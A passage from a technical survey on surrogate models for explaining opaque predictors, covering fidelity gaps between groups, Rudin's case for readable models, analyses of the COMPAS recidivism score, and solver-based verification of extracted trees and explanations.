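As with the surrogate for the bank's loan rule, errors in a small group barely lower overall fidelity. If a group makes up a share p of the population and overall fidelity is F, fidelity within the group can be as low as 1 − (1 − F)/p, or zero if that is negative. A tree with 95% fidelity could mispredict the risk model's output for half of a group that makes up 10% of patients, or for all of a group that makes up 5%.

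Rare predictions cause the same problem. If a forest flags 5% of patients, a surrogate that labels everyone low risk also has 95% fidelity. For such data, *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods, lists the remedy of reporting fidelity separately for each predicted class. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) shows that averages can also mislead for local surrogates. In an experiment with artificial data, the mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the case being explained, where only 4.3% of test points lay.

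Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity differs between real groups. These are their results for surrogates of neural networks, in percentage points:

| Prediction | Groups | Gap with LIME | Gap with a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | sex | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | race, five groups | 12.2 | 7.4 |
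| Death in intensive care | sex | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | race, two groups | 2.4 | 2.3 |

For the bar exam, the gap is an average over all pairs of groups. LIME's overall fidelity was above 85% for every model, but its fidelity for the group with the worst explanations was 21.4 points below the overall figure. Gaps were mostly smaller, and at most 4.5 points, when the original model was a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the inputs.

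The larger group sometimes gets the worse explanations. Judging by the figures for income, LIME was less faithful for men, who make up two thirds of the data. This may be because the network predicts a low income for most women, which is easy to imitate.

Balagopalan and colleagues narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets by retraining LIME with more weight on the cases it had got wrong. They also tried balancing the groups in the tree's training data, which mostly did not help. They advise telling users about the gaps that remain. A surrogate can also look fair when the model it imitates is not. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for studying the fairness of explanations as a subject in its own right.

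### Repeated runs and impossible people

Running the extraction again produces a different tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared each pair node by node. With 2,000 samples per split, 52% of the nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 20,000 samples, the share rose to 67%, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

Fidelity does not measure a surrogate tree's stability, because different trees may give nearly the same labels. When Burger tested local surrogates on the Adult data, drawing a new sample from the same neighbourhood changed the most important feature in 8% of explanations, while the average error stayed the same. A refused applicant might therefore be told that age mattered most, when a second run would have ranked working hours first. *φ-Table* (2025) reports the stability of a surrogate's coefficients separately from its fidelity.

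The choice of artificial cases has a larger effect. Burger compared LIME's standard sampling with sampling real people similar to the person in question. The most important feature differed in 90% of explanations. On similar real people, the squared error was 0.017 with standard sampling and 0.006 with sampling of real people. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of the artificial people from standard sampling as unusual, and 10% of real people. Burger cautions that the two methods differ in several ways, so no single cause explains the results.

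Some of the artificial people used to fit a surrogate could not exist. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features of the Adult data, 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, usually with a negative capital gain or loss. Most people in the data have zero for both, and noise makes each one negative half of the time, so at least one is negative in about 75% of cases. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. A surrogate fitted to such people uses part of its limited complexity to imitate predictions that no applicant will receive.

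Fidelity can also drop when a different provider uses the model. At the first diabetes provider, 30% of patients had a diagnosis of "unspecified hyperlipidemia", a form of high cholesterol, and 2% had "mixed hyperlipidemia". At a second provider, the shares were 18% and 19%. A tree fitted to the first provider's patients may not distinguish the two codes, because so few of those patients had the second, even if the forest treats them differently.

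### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent surrogates can be very faithful when they are allowed to be long. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write formulas to imitate 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. It could only query the models. The formulas had a median of 128 terms and reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, measured on the log-odds scale. A conventional surrogate with 42 terms reproduced 95.9%. For a patient with a risk of 50%, the average error of the longer formulas corresponds to about 3 percentage points, or about 7 when the original was a neural network. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not take in such a formula at a glance.

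They also planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A program written to find those kinds caught all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model.

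*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the straight line in LIME's local surrogates with a curved function. The curve had a lower error than LIME on every data set and model type tested, but it is harder to summarise for a patient than one weight per feature.

Fidelity figures from different evaluations are often not comparable. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removes the features that LIME ranks highest and measures how the prediction changes. LIME's score for a neural network was 0.98 after removing three features and 0.73 after removing 82. For XGBoost, a kind of tree ensemble, it was 0.62 in both cases. The paper calls these scores fidelity, but they do not measure how often a surrogate's output matches the original model's.

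### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of using an opaque model and explaining it with a second one. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. When the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users don't know which. Even perfect agreement would not show that both models use the same features. Using a surrogate also gives developers two models to debug. Rudin's main example is the COMPAS score, the subject of the next section.

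Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age or a diagnosis. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about them.

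Some surrogates are exact, such as the single trees compiled from tree ensembles that Vidal and Ferry describe, so explanations need not be wrong. But an exact tree does not help much if it has thousands of nodes. When a surrogate is only approximate, a user can run both models on the case in question and see whether they agree. This catches wrong labels, but the surrogate may still give the right label for the wrong reasons.

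The evidence is mixed on whether readable models are less accurate. Bastani and colleagues write that choosing a readable model often means giving up accuracy, and TREPAN's results on heart disease support them. Rudin objects that such comparisons unfairly judge readable models by decision-tree algorithms from the 1980s. The stroke models support Rudin. Liu and Yang measured how often each model gives a higher risk to a patient with a bad outcome than to one without. All of their unaltered models scored between 78.9% and 79.4%, and none beat logistic regression. A hospital with these data would have no reason to choose a neural network, though this might not hold for images or free text.

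The strength of Rudin's objection also depends on what people use the surrogate for. The diabetes tree could help researchers find the group with nail fungus even if it was wrong about some patients, because they could check that group in the forest. The objection is much stronger when a patient receives a surrogate's output as the reason for a decision, because the patient usually can't check it against the original model.

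Regulators and patients also seldom choose the model. Rudin accepts that companies can profit from keeping a model opaque, and sees policy as the only way around this. Without such a policy, outsiders have to examine whatever model the company uses.

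## The COMPAS recidivism score examined both ways

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts and parole boards in many parts of the United States consult its scores. Equivant (formerly Northpointe), which sells COMPAS, keeps the formula secret, so outsiders have had to study the program through records of past scores. Researchers have fitted surrogate models to those records and also put them into a theorem prover.

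### ProPublica's findings and the developer's reply

Most research on COMPAS uses data that ProPublica, a US news organisation, published in 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, which uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the pretrial scores with criminal records and looked for new offences within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 as low. The reporters counted any higher score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

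| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored above low, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored above low | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that such a score indicates about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, as the last row shows. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a score generally cannot satisfy both criteria, for the reasons given in the section on hiring. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply in a journal of the federal courts, also argues that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and did not show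 bias.

Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files. This error raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%, but it hardly changes the error rates on which ProPublica based its accusation.

ProPublica also fitted a regression, a simple surrogate model, to 6,172 scores. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to be scored medium or high risk than white defendants who matched them on sex, age group, number of prior offences, type of charge and whether they later reoffended.

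COMPAS has no question about race, but some of its questions could stand in for race, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. ProPublica reported that the scores come from 137 questions. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of these concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

### Comparing the scores with what happened

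Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted two readable models to fewer than 7,000 of ProPublica's records. One imitates the COMPAS scores, and the other predicts who reoffended. Both have the form

prediction = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(race) + h₃(number of prior offences) + …,

where each h is a curve, or a set of values, that a reader can see on a graph. Because the models have the same form and use the same people, one can subtract the curves. If the imitation adds more for some group than the outcome model does, COMPAS seems to assign that group more risk than the records support.

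The researchers first tested the method on models they already knew something about. On 126,457 records of police stops in New York, it recovered the exact weights of a published three-item score. For a Chicago police score, it gave almost no weight to the eight features, including race and sex, that the police said they had not used.

For COMPAS, the two models agreed on the effect of prior offences, and on the effect of age between 20 and 70. They disagreed on several groups:

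- The scores implied more risk for Black defendants, and less for white defendants, than the outcomes did.
- They implied more risk for women and less for men.
- They implied low risk at ages 18 and 19, where reoffending was probably highest.

ProPublica's figures support the result for women. Among people with high scores, 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The evidence on the youngest defendants is weaker, because only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20. The result for race also depends on how well new arrests and charges measure new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, COMPAS overstates their risk by more than the comparison shows.

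The imitation was not very faithful, with a typical error of 2 points on the 10-point scale. If scores were evenly spread from 1 to 10, guessing 5.5 for everybody would give an error of 2.9, so the model would account for roughly half of the variation. A random forest did no better, and 3,000 extra scores reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked something COMPAS uses, and they devised a test for it. If, for example, COMPAS adds points for unemployment, unemployed people reoffend more often, and the data do not record who has a job, then both models will tend to be wrong about the same people and their errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other scores they studied. The COMPAS correlation is weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

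The test can detect a missing feature only if the feature also helps to predict reoffending. It would therefore miss a question that raises people's scores without helping to predict reoffending, and such a question would be especially hard to justify.

Missing features also make the finding about race harder to interpret. If employment is missing from the data and differs between Black and white defendants, some of employment's effect will appear in the imitation as an effect of race. The comparison can show that Black defendants score higher than their recorded histories warrant, but not which part of the formula is responsible.

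### How an assumption about age can look like an effect of race

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) make this objection to both earlier analyses. They think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form of model, but object to fitting all its parts at once when many inputs are missing. They tried instead to isolate the effect of age.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending, where each w is an undisclosed weight:

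score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

Only the two ages can lower the score. The lowest possible score at any age therefore belongs to someone who was first arrested at that age and has no points for anything else. If the data include such a person at most ages, plotting the lowest scores against age will show the effect of age, even though many other inputs are missing. According to the guide, those scores should form a straight line.

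The lowest values of the general score, which should have a similar form, fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. These are points on the raw scale, before COMPAS converts the result to a number from 1 to 10.

The shape of the curve matters because ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Suppose a score depended only on age and followed this curve. If all the Black defendants in the middle group were 30 and all the white ones were 35, the Black defendants would score about a quarter of a point higher. The regression treats everyone in the group as the same age, so it would attribute the difference to race.

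Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left from criminal history, with and without race. Leaving out race increased the error by only 2% to 3%, for example from 0.506 to 0.521 with boosted tree ensembles. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

But a small increase in error can hide a sizeable difference between groups. If race shifted the scores of half the defendants by a quarter of a point and was unrelated to the other inputs, leaving it out would raise the error from 0.506 to 0.521, the same increase as in the study. A young adult would have to be more than four years younger for their score to change by a quarter of a point. The study gives good reason to distrust the size of ProPublica's race effect, but it does not rule out a substantial one.

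The reconstruction also rests on assumptions that only Northpointe could check. The researchers fitted the general age curve to 100 people who appeared to have no points for anything else, but the researchers had no answers to the 22 questions on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score. Their curve is highest for the youngest defendants, whereas Tan and colleagues' imitation gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk. The missing answers could explain the disagreement if they vary with age, but researchers cannot tell from the public data which curve is closer to the real formula.

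Northpointe's response seems to confirm part of the analysis. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a reply to commentators, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the company as calling the guide's formula "a clearly informal description", and infer that the program probably does transform age. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the effect of criminal history, which they had called weak, became somewhat clearer.

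The 2018 preprint of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness* also shows how age can produce the disparities in ProPublica's table. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white ones. A rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger wrongly flags Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones, and misses white reoffenders about 10 points more often than Black ones. The abstract describes this rule as just as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the gaps for COMPAS are about twice as large, at roughly 20 points.

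### Deontic temporal logic

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, which they revised in March 2026, take the other route. Deontic logic is the logic of duties and permissions. Its usual interpretation considers all the acceptable ways the world could be:

- Oφ, "φ is obligatory", means that φ is true in every acceptable world.
- Pφ, "φ is permitted", means that φ is true in at least one of them.
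- ¬Pφ, "φ is forbidden", means that φ is true in none of them.

Temporal logic adds □φ, "always φ", which means that φ is true now and at every later time, and ◇φ, "eventually φ", which means that it is true now or at some later time. Together, these can express rules that ordinary logic handles awkwardly. One of the properties for COMPAS is

□(σ → ◇Pβ),

where σ means that a person has a score of 5 or more, and β that the person can appeal. In plain words, anyone whom COMPAS labels a likely reoffender must always have permission to appeal at some point. Another property is

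¬P(η → σ),

where η stands for a sensitive attribute, in this case being Black. Priya and Rao read it as a ban on labelling people as likely reoffenders because of such attributes.

They wrote five properties for COMPAS and five for a system that approves loans, and used the SMT solver Z3 to check them:

| | COMPAS | Result | Loan system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | may assess people with prior offences | met | must decide every application | met |
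| b | must assess people without using sensitive attributes | violated | must approve anyone with a sufficient credit score or income | met |
| c | must not label people because of sensitive attributes | violated | must treat similar applicants alike | violated |
| d | must not label people who have no prior offences | violated | must not decide because of sensitive attributes | violated |
| e | must let labelled people appeal eventually | met | must let refused applicants appeal eventually | met |

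They conclude that neither system is ethical, since an ethical system would have to meet all five of its properties.

### What the solver received

Z3 received facts about people in a public dataset: whether each person had prior offences, had a score of at least 5, had reoffended, and was Black. It then tested whether these facts were consistent with each property. It did not receive the COMPAS program or a model trained to imitate it. Priya and Rao acknowledge this, and write that their results are not claims about the correctness of deployed systems.

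The way the properties were translated into formulas further limits what the results establish. In property (b) for COMPAS, "assesses the person" is represented by the column that records whether the person reoffended, and "without using sensitive attributes" by "the person is not Black". The formula therefore requires everyone who is not Black to have reoffended. A single white defendant who did not reoffend violates it, regardless of the COMPAS score.

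Property (c) has a logical flaw. It requires "if η then σ" to be false for everybody, and that statement is false only when η is true and σ is false. Read literally, the formula therefore holds only if every defendant is Black and has a low score. The matching loan property, (d), holds only if every applicant is a woman and the bank refuses them all. Any realistic system would violate both formulas, however fair it was.

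Some of the favourable results are just as uninformative. The data do not record appeals, so the published algorithm treats an appeal as available whenever a COMPAS score is "High" or a loan has been refused. Property (a) for loans requires each application to be approved or not approved, which is true of any application. The "always" operator adds nothing either, because the algorithm repeats the same facts about each person at every point in time.

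The published algorithm also gives the solver no rules for what "obligatory" and "permitted" mean. Z3 could therefore satisfy property (b) for COMPAS by treating everything as obligatory, so the reported violation must come from a different version of the formula. Elsewhere, the paper includes a version of the formula without the obligation.

The clearest problem with the loan system is that it violates property (c), since two applicants with similar credit scores and incomes received different decisions. Priya and Rao attribute this to a disparity between men and women. But the formula compares only credit scores and incomes, so different decisions for two men with different debts could also violate it.

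### What records of past scores can establish

Property (d) for COMPAS was meant to forbid scores of 5 or more for people without prior offences. Although the real program is secret, a single reliable record of such a score would prove that it violates this requirement. That would not settle whether the program should meet the requirement, because COMPAS depends heavily on age, and a 19-year-old with no prior offences may get a medium score for that reason alone.

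Rudin and colleagues used records similarly, looking for people with long criminal histories and very low scores. One man had 28 charges, including 11 for robbery with a deadly weapon, and the lowest possible score for violence. If the guide's description is right, such a score should be impossible unless someone entered the wrong data or left some out. The record alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, but it gives an auditor a specific case to investigate.

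Records cannot show that a requirement holds for people who are not in them, or directly show whether changing only a person's race would change the score. Because race is not an input, it is trivial to prove that the score would not change, as with age in the German triage model. That proof would not answer ProPublica's complaint, which concerns different error rates and questions that may act as substitutes for race.

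With the formula, a verifier could check more useful properties, such as whether changing only the answer to the question about finding a job can ever move someone from low to medium risk. Rudin and colleagues count at most 26 questions behind the violence score. If the formula is a weighted sum in which the weight on age changes at a few points, as they suspect, an SMT solver should be able to check such properties easily.

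| | Surrogates of COMPAS | Priya and Rao's check | A proof about the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | past scores and criminal records | past scores and criminal records | the exact formula |
| Main assumptions | missing inputs do not distort the result, or the formula has a certain shape | the data columns and formulas express the ethical requirements | the specification expresses the requirement, and the county runs the same formula |
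| Kind of conclusion | an estimate of how scores vary with age, race and other features | whether a set of records is consistent with a formula | whether a property holds for every possible set of answers |
| Use to a court | a reason to demand disclosure or treat some groups' scores with caution | little, with the published formulas | assurance about a stated property, or a concrete violation |
| Use to a defendant | evidence about people with similar records | very little | proof that a particular answer did or did not matter |

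### Glenn Rodríguez and the disputed answer

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after someone entered incorrect information on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not show that it had affected his score, because he did not know how COMPAS weighed the answer. A surrogate, which provides evidence about a group rather than proof about one person, would have been little help. Its typical error of 2 points was too large to reliably show the effect of one answer, and its data might not include the question at all.

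Anyone with the formula could have corrected the answer and recalculated the score without an advanced method. A solver would be useful if several answers were disputed, because it could check whether any combination of them would have changed the risk category.

In the 2016 *Loomis* case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the use of COMPAS in sentencing, emphasising that the score is only advisory and that judges may disregard it. It also required any report containing a score to include a warning that Northpointe keeps the weights secret. Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who does not know how much a young age adds to a score will have trouble deciding how much to subtract for a new drug treatment programme. According to Northpointe, every agency that uses its instruments has full access to their inputs and scoring logic. An agency could therefore recalculate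 a disputed score or commission a proof, but the defendant would have to rely on the agency to do so.

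## Proofs about extracted decision trees and about explanations

Researchers studied COMPAS separately with surrogate models and with a theorem prover, but the two methods can also be combined. One way is to extract a decision tree from a neural network and prove properties of the tree. Another is to use a solver to prove that an explanation of a single decision is correct.

### Extracting a tree and verifying it

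In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present VIPER, which imitates a neural network that plays a game or controls a machine. The network has learned by trial and error, and it can estimate the future reward of each possible action. VIPER works in rounds:

1. The network plays some games, and VIPER records each situation and the network's action.
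2. VIPER fits a decision tree to the records.
3. The tree plays the next games. VIPER records the situations that come up, but labels each with the action the network would have chosen.
4. VIPER adds these records to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and returns to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 3 is necessary because a small mistake can lead the tree into situations that the network never reaches. A tree trained only on records of the network's own games would not learn how to recover from those situations.

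VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is costly. The weight of a situation s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the reward the network expects if it plays on as usual, and the second term is the reward it expects after the worst possible action a. In the video game Pong, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large just before it reaches the paddle. Ordinary fidelity counts every disagreement equally. A tree that played Atari's Pong perfectly needed 7,967 nodes when all disagreements counted equally, but only 769 with VIPER's weights.

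| Task | Nodes in the tree | What the researchers proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | in five game situations, how far the inputs can shift without changing the move | under 3 seconds each |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | the paddle never misses the ball (after a repair) | under 5 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | the pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
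| Balancing a pole on the spot | 3 | the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance | 3.9 seconds |

The two results about the pole use simplified equations of motion. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran a verifier on a neural network for Atari Pong in the same five situations. The verifier took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of them, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

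The proof for simplified Pong covers games of any length. The ball starts in the upper half of a screen 20 units high and moves at least one unit vertically per step, so it should be back in the upper half within 40 steps. An SMT solver only has to check that the paddle never misses during those steps. The same argument then applies each time the ball returns to the upper half.

### Deploying the tree or keeping the network

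In 50 test games of simplified Pong, both the network and the tree had perfect scores, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and misses the ball. The researchers added a node to the tree for this case and then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem.

The network did not miss the ball in this case, so the fault arose when VIPER copied the network. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether the network has other faults. The proof covers the program that plays only if the repaired tree replaces the network. If the network stays in use, the repair has also made the tree less like it.

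The same choice arises with a network that assesses patients or loan applicants. Replacing it with a verified tree is close to what Rudin recommends, but it can reduce performance. For a simulated running robot, the extracted tree scored about 4% less than the network and had 9,757 nodes. A solver can check a tree of that size, but a person could hardly follow it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER's deep trees for this reason. An outside auditor may be able to extract and verify a tree but cannot make a company use it.

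### What carries over to the original model

A proof about a surrogate can still support a weaker conclusion about the original if the two models' scores are usually close. Let f(x) be the original model's score for applicant x, and s(x) the surrogate's. Suppose scores must never fall below a threshold t.

1. A solver proves that s(x) ≥ t + δ for every x in the input domain.
2. For applicants drawn from a stated distribution, the two scores differ by at most δ with probability at least 1 − ε.
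3. Whenever they differ by at most δ, f(x) ≥ s(x) − δ ≥ t.

The original therefore meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − ε on that distribution. The surrogate's score must exceed the threshold by the margin δ, since otherwise a small difference between the two scores could put the original's score below the threshold.

The proof about the surrogate holds for every input, but the conclusion about the original system does not. The exceptions may all be in one small group, as with the surrogate for the bank's loan rule.

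Individual fairness is harder to transfer because it compares two scores. If the surrogate gives a woman and an otherwise identical man the same score, the original's scores for them can still differ by as much as 2δ. This limit holds only if the surrogate's score is within δ of the original's for both people. One of them is usually hypothetical, so the auditor would also have to measure the surrogate's errors on applicants whose recorded sex has been changed.

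Sequences of decisions are harder still. If a tree matched a network's move 99.9% of the time and the disagreements were independent, they would have a 22% chance of differing at least once in 250 steps. After that, the network could be in a situation that the tree would never have reached.

### Estimating δ and ε

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, show how to find δ for a chosen ε. Conformal inference uses a model's errors on known cases to bound its error on the next one. The researchers split the data in half, fit the surrogate to one half, and sort its errors on the other half from smallest to largest. If that half has m cases, δ is the error at position

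k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and approves those with at least 60. A regulator wants to know whether everyone in the top income band with a permanent job gets a loan. The regulator obtains the scores of 198 randomly chosen such applicants, fits a tree to 99 of them, and measures its errors on the other 99. For ε = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 4 points, δ = 4. If the lowest score that the tree gives any such applicant is 64, the bank's model will approve the next one with probability at least 95%. If the tree's lowest score is 62, the result is inconclusive.

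The sample has to come from the group the requirement concerns, because errors that are rare among all applicants can be common in a small group. Fan and colleagues therefore draw a new sample whenever they divide the input domain into smaller regions.

The 95% is also an average over all the samples the regulator might have drawn. With 99 test cases, there is about a 2.5% chance that the true share of applicants within δ is below 90%. The regulator has to repeat the calculation if the kind of people who apply changes.

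Fan and colleagues tested the method on simulated vehicles, aircraft and an artificial pancreas. Their surrogates predicted the margin by which a system met its requirement, such as how far a patient's blood glucose stayed below a limit. For a patient who eats five meals a day, they labelled the whole range of meal times and sizes safe at the 95% level, although 6.6% of it was unsafe in their own reference simulations. This may be because they used only ten simulations per region. Half of those were used to test the surrogate, which gives only five prediction errors, but the formula for the 95% level uses the sixth smallest error. The method needs at least 19 test cases at that level.

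The regulator can check a single requirement more simply without a surrogate. If 59 randomly chosen applicants of the relevant kind all got loans, the regulator could be 95% confident that at least 95% of such applicants do. A surrogate is more useful when there are many requirements. Whenever the two scores are within δ of each other, the original meets every threshold requirement that the surrogate meets by a margin of δ. The regulator can therefore check any number of these requirements without increasing ε.

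Access to the original program sometimes makes it possible to remove ε. In *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024), a learning program fits a decision tree that sorts a system's states into a few classes, and a solver checks the tree against every possible state. If the solver finds a counterexample, the learning program adds it to the data and fits the tree again.

Once the solver accepts the tree, a property holds for the simplified system exactly when it holds for the original, provided the property doesn't depend on the number of steps. Abate and colleagues demonstrated this on programs that work with whole numbers, which are much easier to analyse than large neural networks. One of their examples takes two whole numbers and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The method finds that, for unequal numbers, the program stops if both are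 positive and otherwise runs forever.

### Explanations with a proof

A solver can also prove that an explanation of one decision is correct, without using a surrogate. João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and others have developed logic-based explanations, also called abductive explanations. Such an explanation is a set of an applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the other features. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any value would lose the guarantee.

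Suppose a lender uses this decision tree:

- With a permanent job and low debts, approve.
- With a permanent job and high debts, approve only if the applicant has savings.
- Without a permanent job but with low debts, approve only if the applicant has savings.
- Without a permanent job and with high debts, refuse.

An applicant with a permanent job, high debts and no savings is refused. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, find an explanation by starting with all the values and trying to remove them one at a time:

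| Value removed | Could the decision now change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| permanent job | no, high debts and no savings always lead to refusal | leave it out |
| high debts | yes, with low debts and a permanent job | keep it |
| no savings | yes, with savings and a permanent job | keep it |

The explanation is "high debts and no savings". The applicant's path through the tree also includes her permanent job, which counted in her favour. For a larger model, we can answer the question in the middle column by using a solver to search for an input that has the same remaining values but gets a different decision.

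Removing values one at a time guarantees a minimal explanation, but a shorter one that uses other values may exist. Finding the shortest is much harder. There can be several minimal explanations, and the order of removal determines which one the method finds.

This matters when one of the values is a protected attribute. The bank's loan rule from the first section approves an applicant when i + j − g ≥ 4, so it refuses a member of group 1 in income band 0 and job band 3. The refusal has two minimal explanations, "income band 0 and job band 3" and "income band 0 and group 1". Both are correct, so a bank that would rather not mention the group could give only the first.

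Changing this applicant's group would not change the decision, since 0 + 3 is still below 4. In general, changing only a protected attribute can change a decision exactly when the attribute appears in every minimal explanation. For example, an applicant in group 1 with i = 2 and j = 2 has only one explanation, which contains all three values. To find discrimination against a particular applicant, an auditor therefore needs to know whether any explanation leaves the attribute out, and can check this by starting the removals with that attribute.

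### Testing LIME and Anchor

The same solver can test explanations from other methods. Ignatiev and colleagues tested LIME and Anchor, a later method from LIME's developers that gives a short rule instead of a weight for each feature. They trained tree ensembles on five data sets and asked the solver whether each explanation guaranteed the model's prediction. These are the shares of explanations for which it found a counterexample:

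| Data | LIME | Anchor | Average length of Anchor's rules | Average length after repair or shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, 12 features | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Online lending, 9 features | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending in North Carolina, 15 features | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS records, 11 features | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German Credit, 21 features | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

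In four of the five data sets, most explanations did not guarantee the prediction. Some of the others were longer than necessary. On the COMPAS records, for example, 20.6% of LIME's explanations guaranteed the prediction but included at least one value that could be left out.

An explanation failed the test if it had a single counterexample anywhere in the input domain, even one describing a person who doesn't exist. This is stricter than what either method aims for. Anchor's rules are meant to hold for most similar cases, and LIME doesn't produce rules, so the researchers treated its highest-ranked features as if they were a rule.

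But some of the counterexamples are real. In a small data set about animals, Anchor gave a rule of four features, including the absence of hair and fins, to explain why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile. A toad in the same data set also fits the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Someone who read the rule as the reason for the classification would be wrong about the model.

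Checking an explanation takes one solver query, which took 1.3 seconds on average for German Credit and less than 0.2 seconds for the other data sets. Repairing an explanation that failed the check took about 8 seconds for German Credit and less than half a second for the rest. A lender could therefore generate an initial explanation with LIME or Anchor and check it with a solver, if the model is a tree ensemble of this size.

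### Larger models

Neural networks are much harder to explain in this way. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that methods for computing one explanation are fast for decision trees but do not scale to neural networks in practice. Some researchers therefore compute the explanation on a surrogate, but Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the guarantee may then not hold for the original model.

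Their own method works on the network itself. It first uses quick estimates of the network's outputs to remove many irrelevant pixels at once, then tests the rest with an exact solver. It can't remove every pixel that is irrelevant on its own, because two such pixels may matter together. In the lender's tree, for example, an applicant with a permanent job, low debts and savings would still get a loan if any one of these changed, but not if two did.

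Boumazouza and colleagues tested the method on four networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs. The explanations contained between 114 and 333 pixels on average, and took between 9 seconds and 2.3 minutes to compute. The guarantees cover only small changes in the brightness of pixels outside the explanation. They also report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. The ResNet was small, and the method relied on estimates that may leave irrelevant pixels in the explanation.

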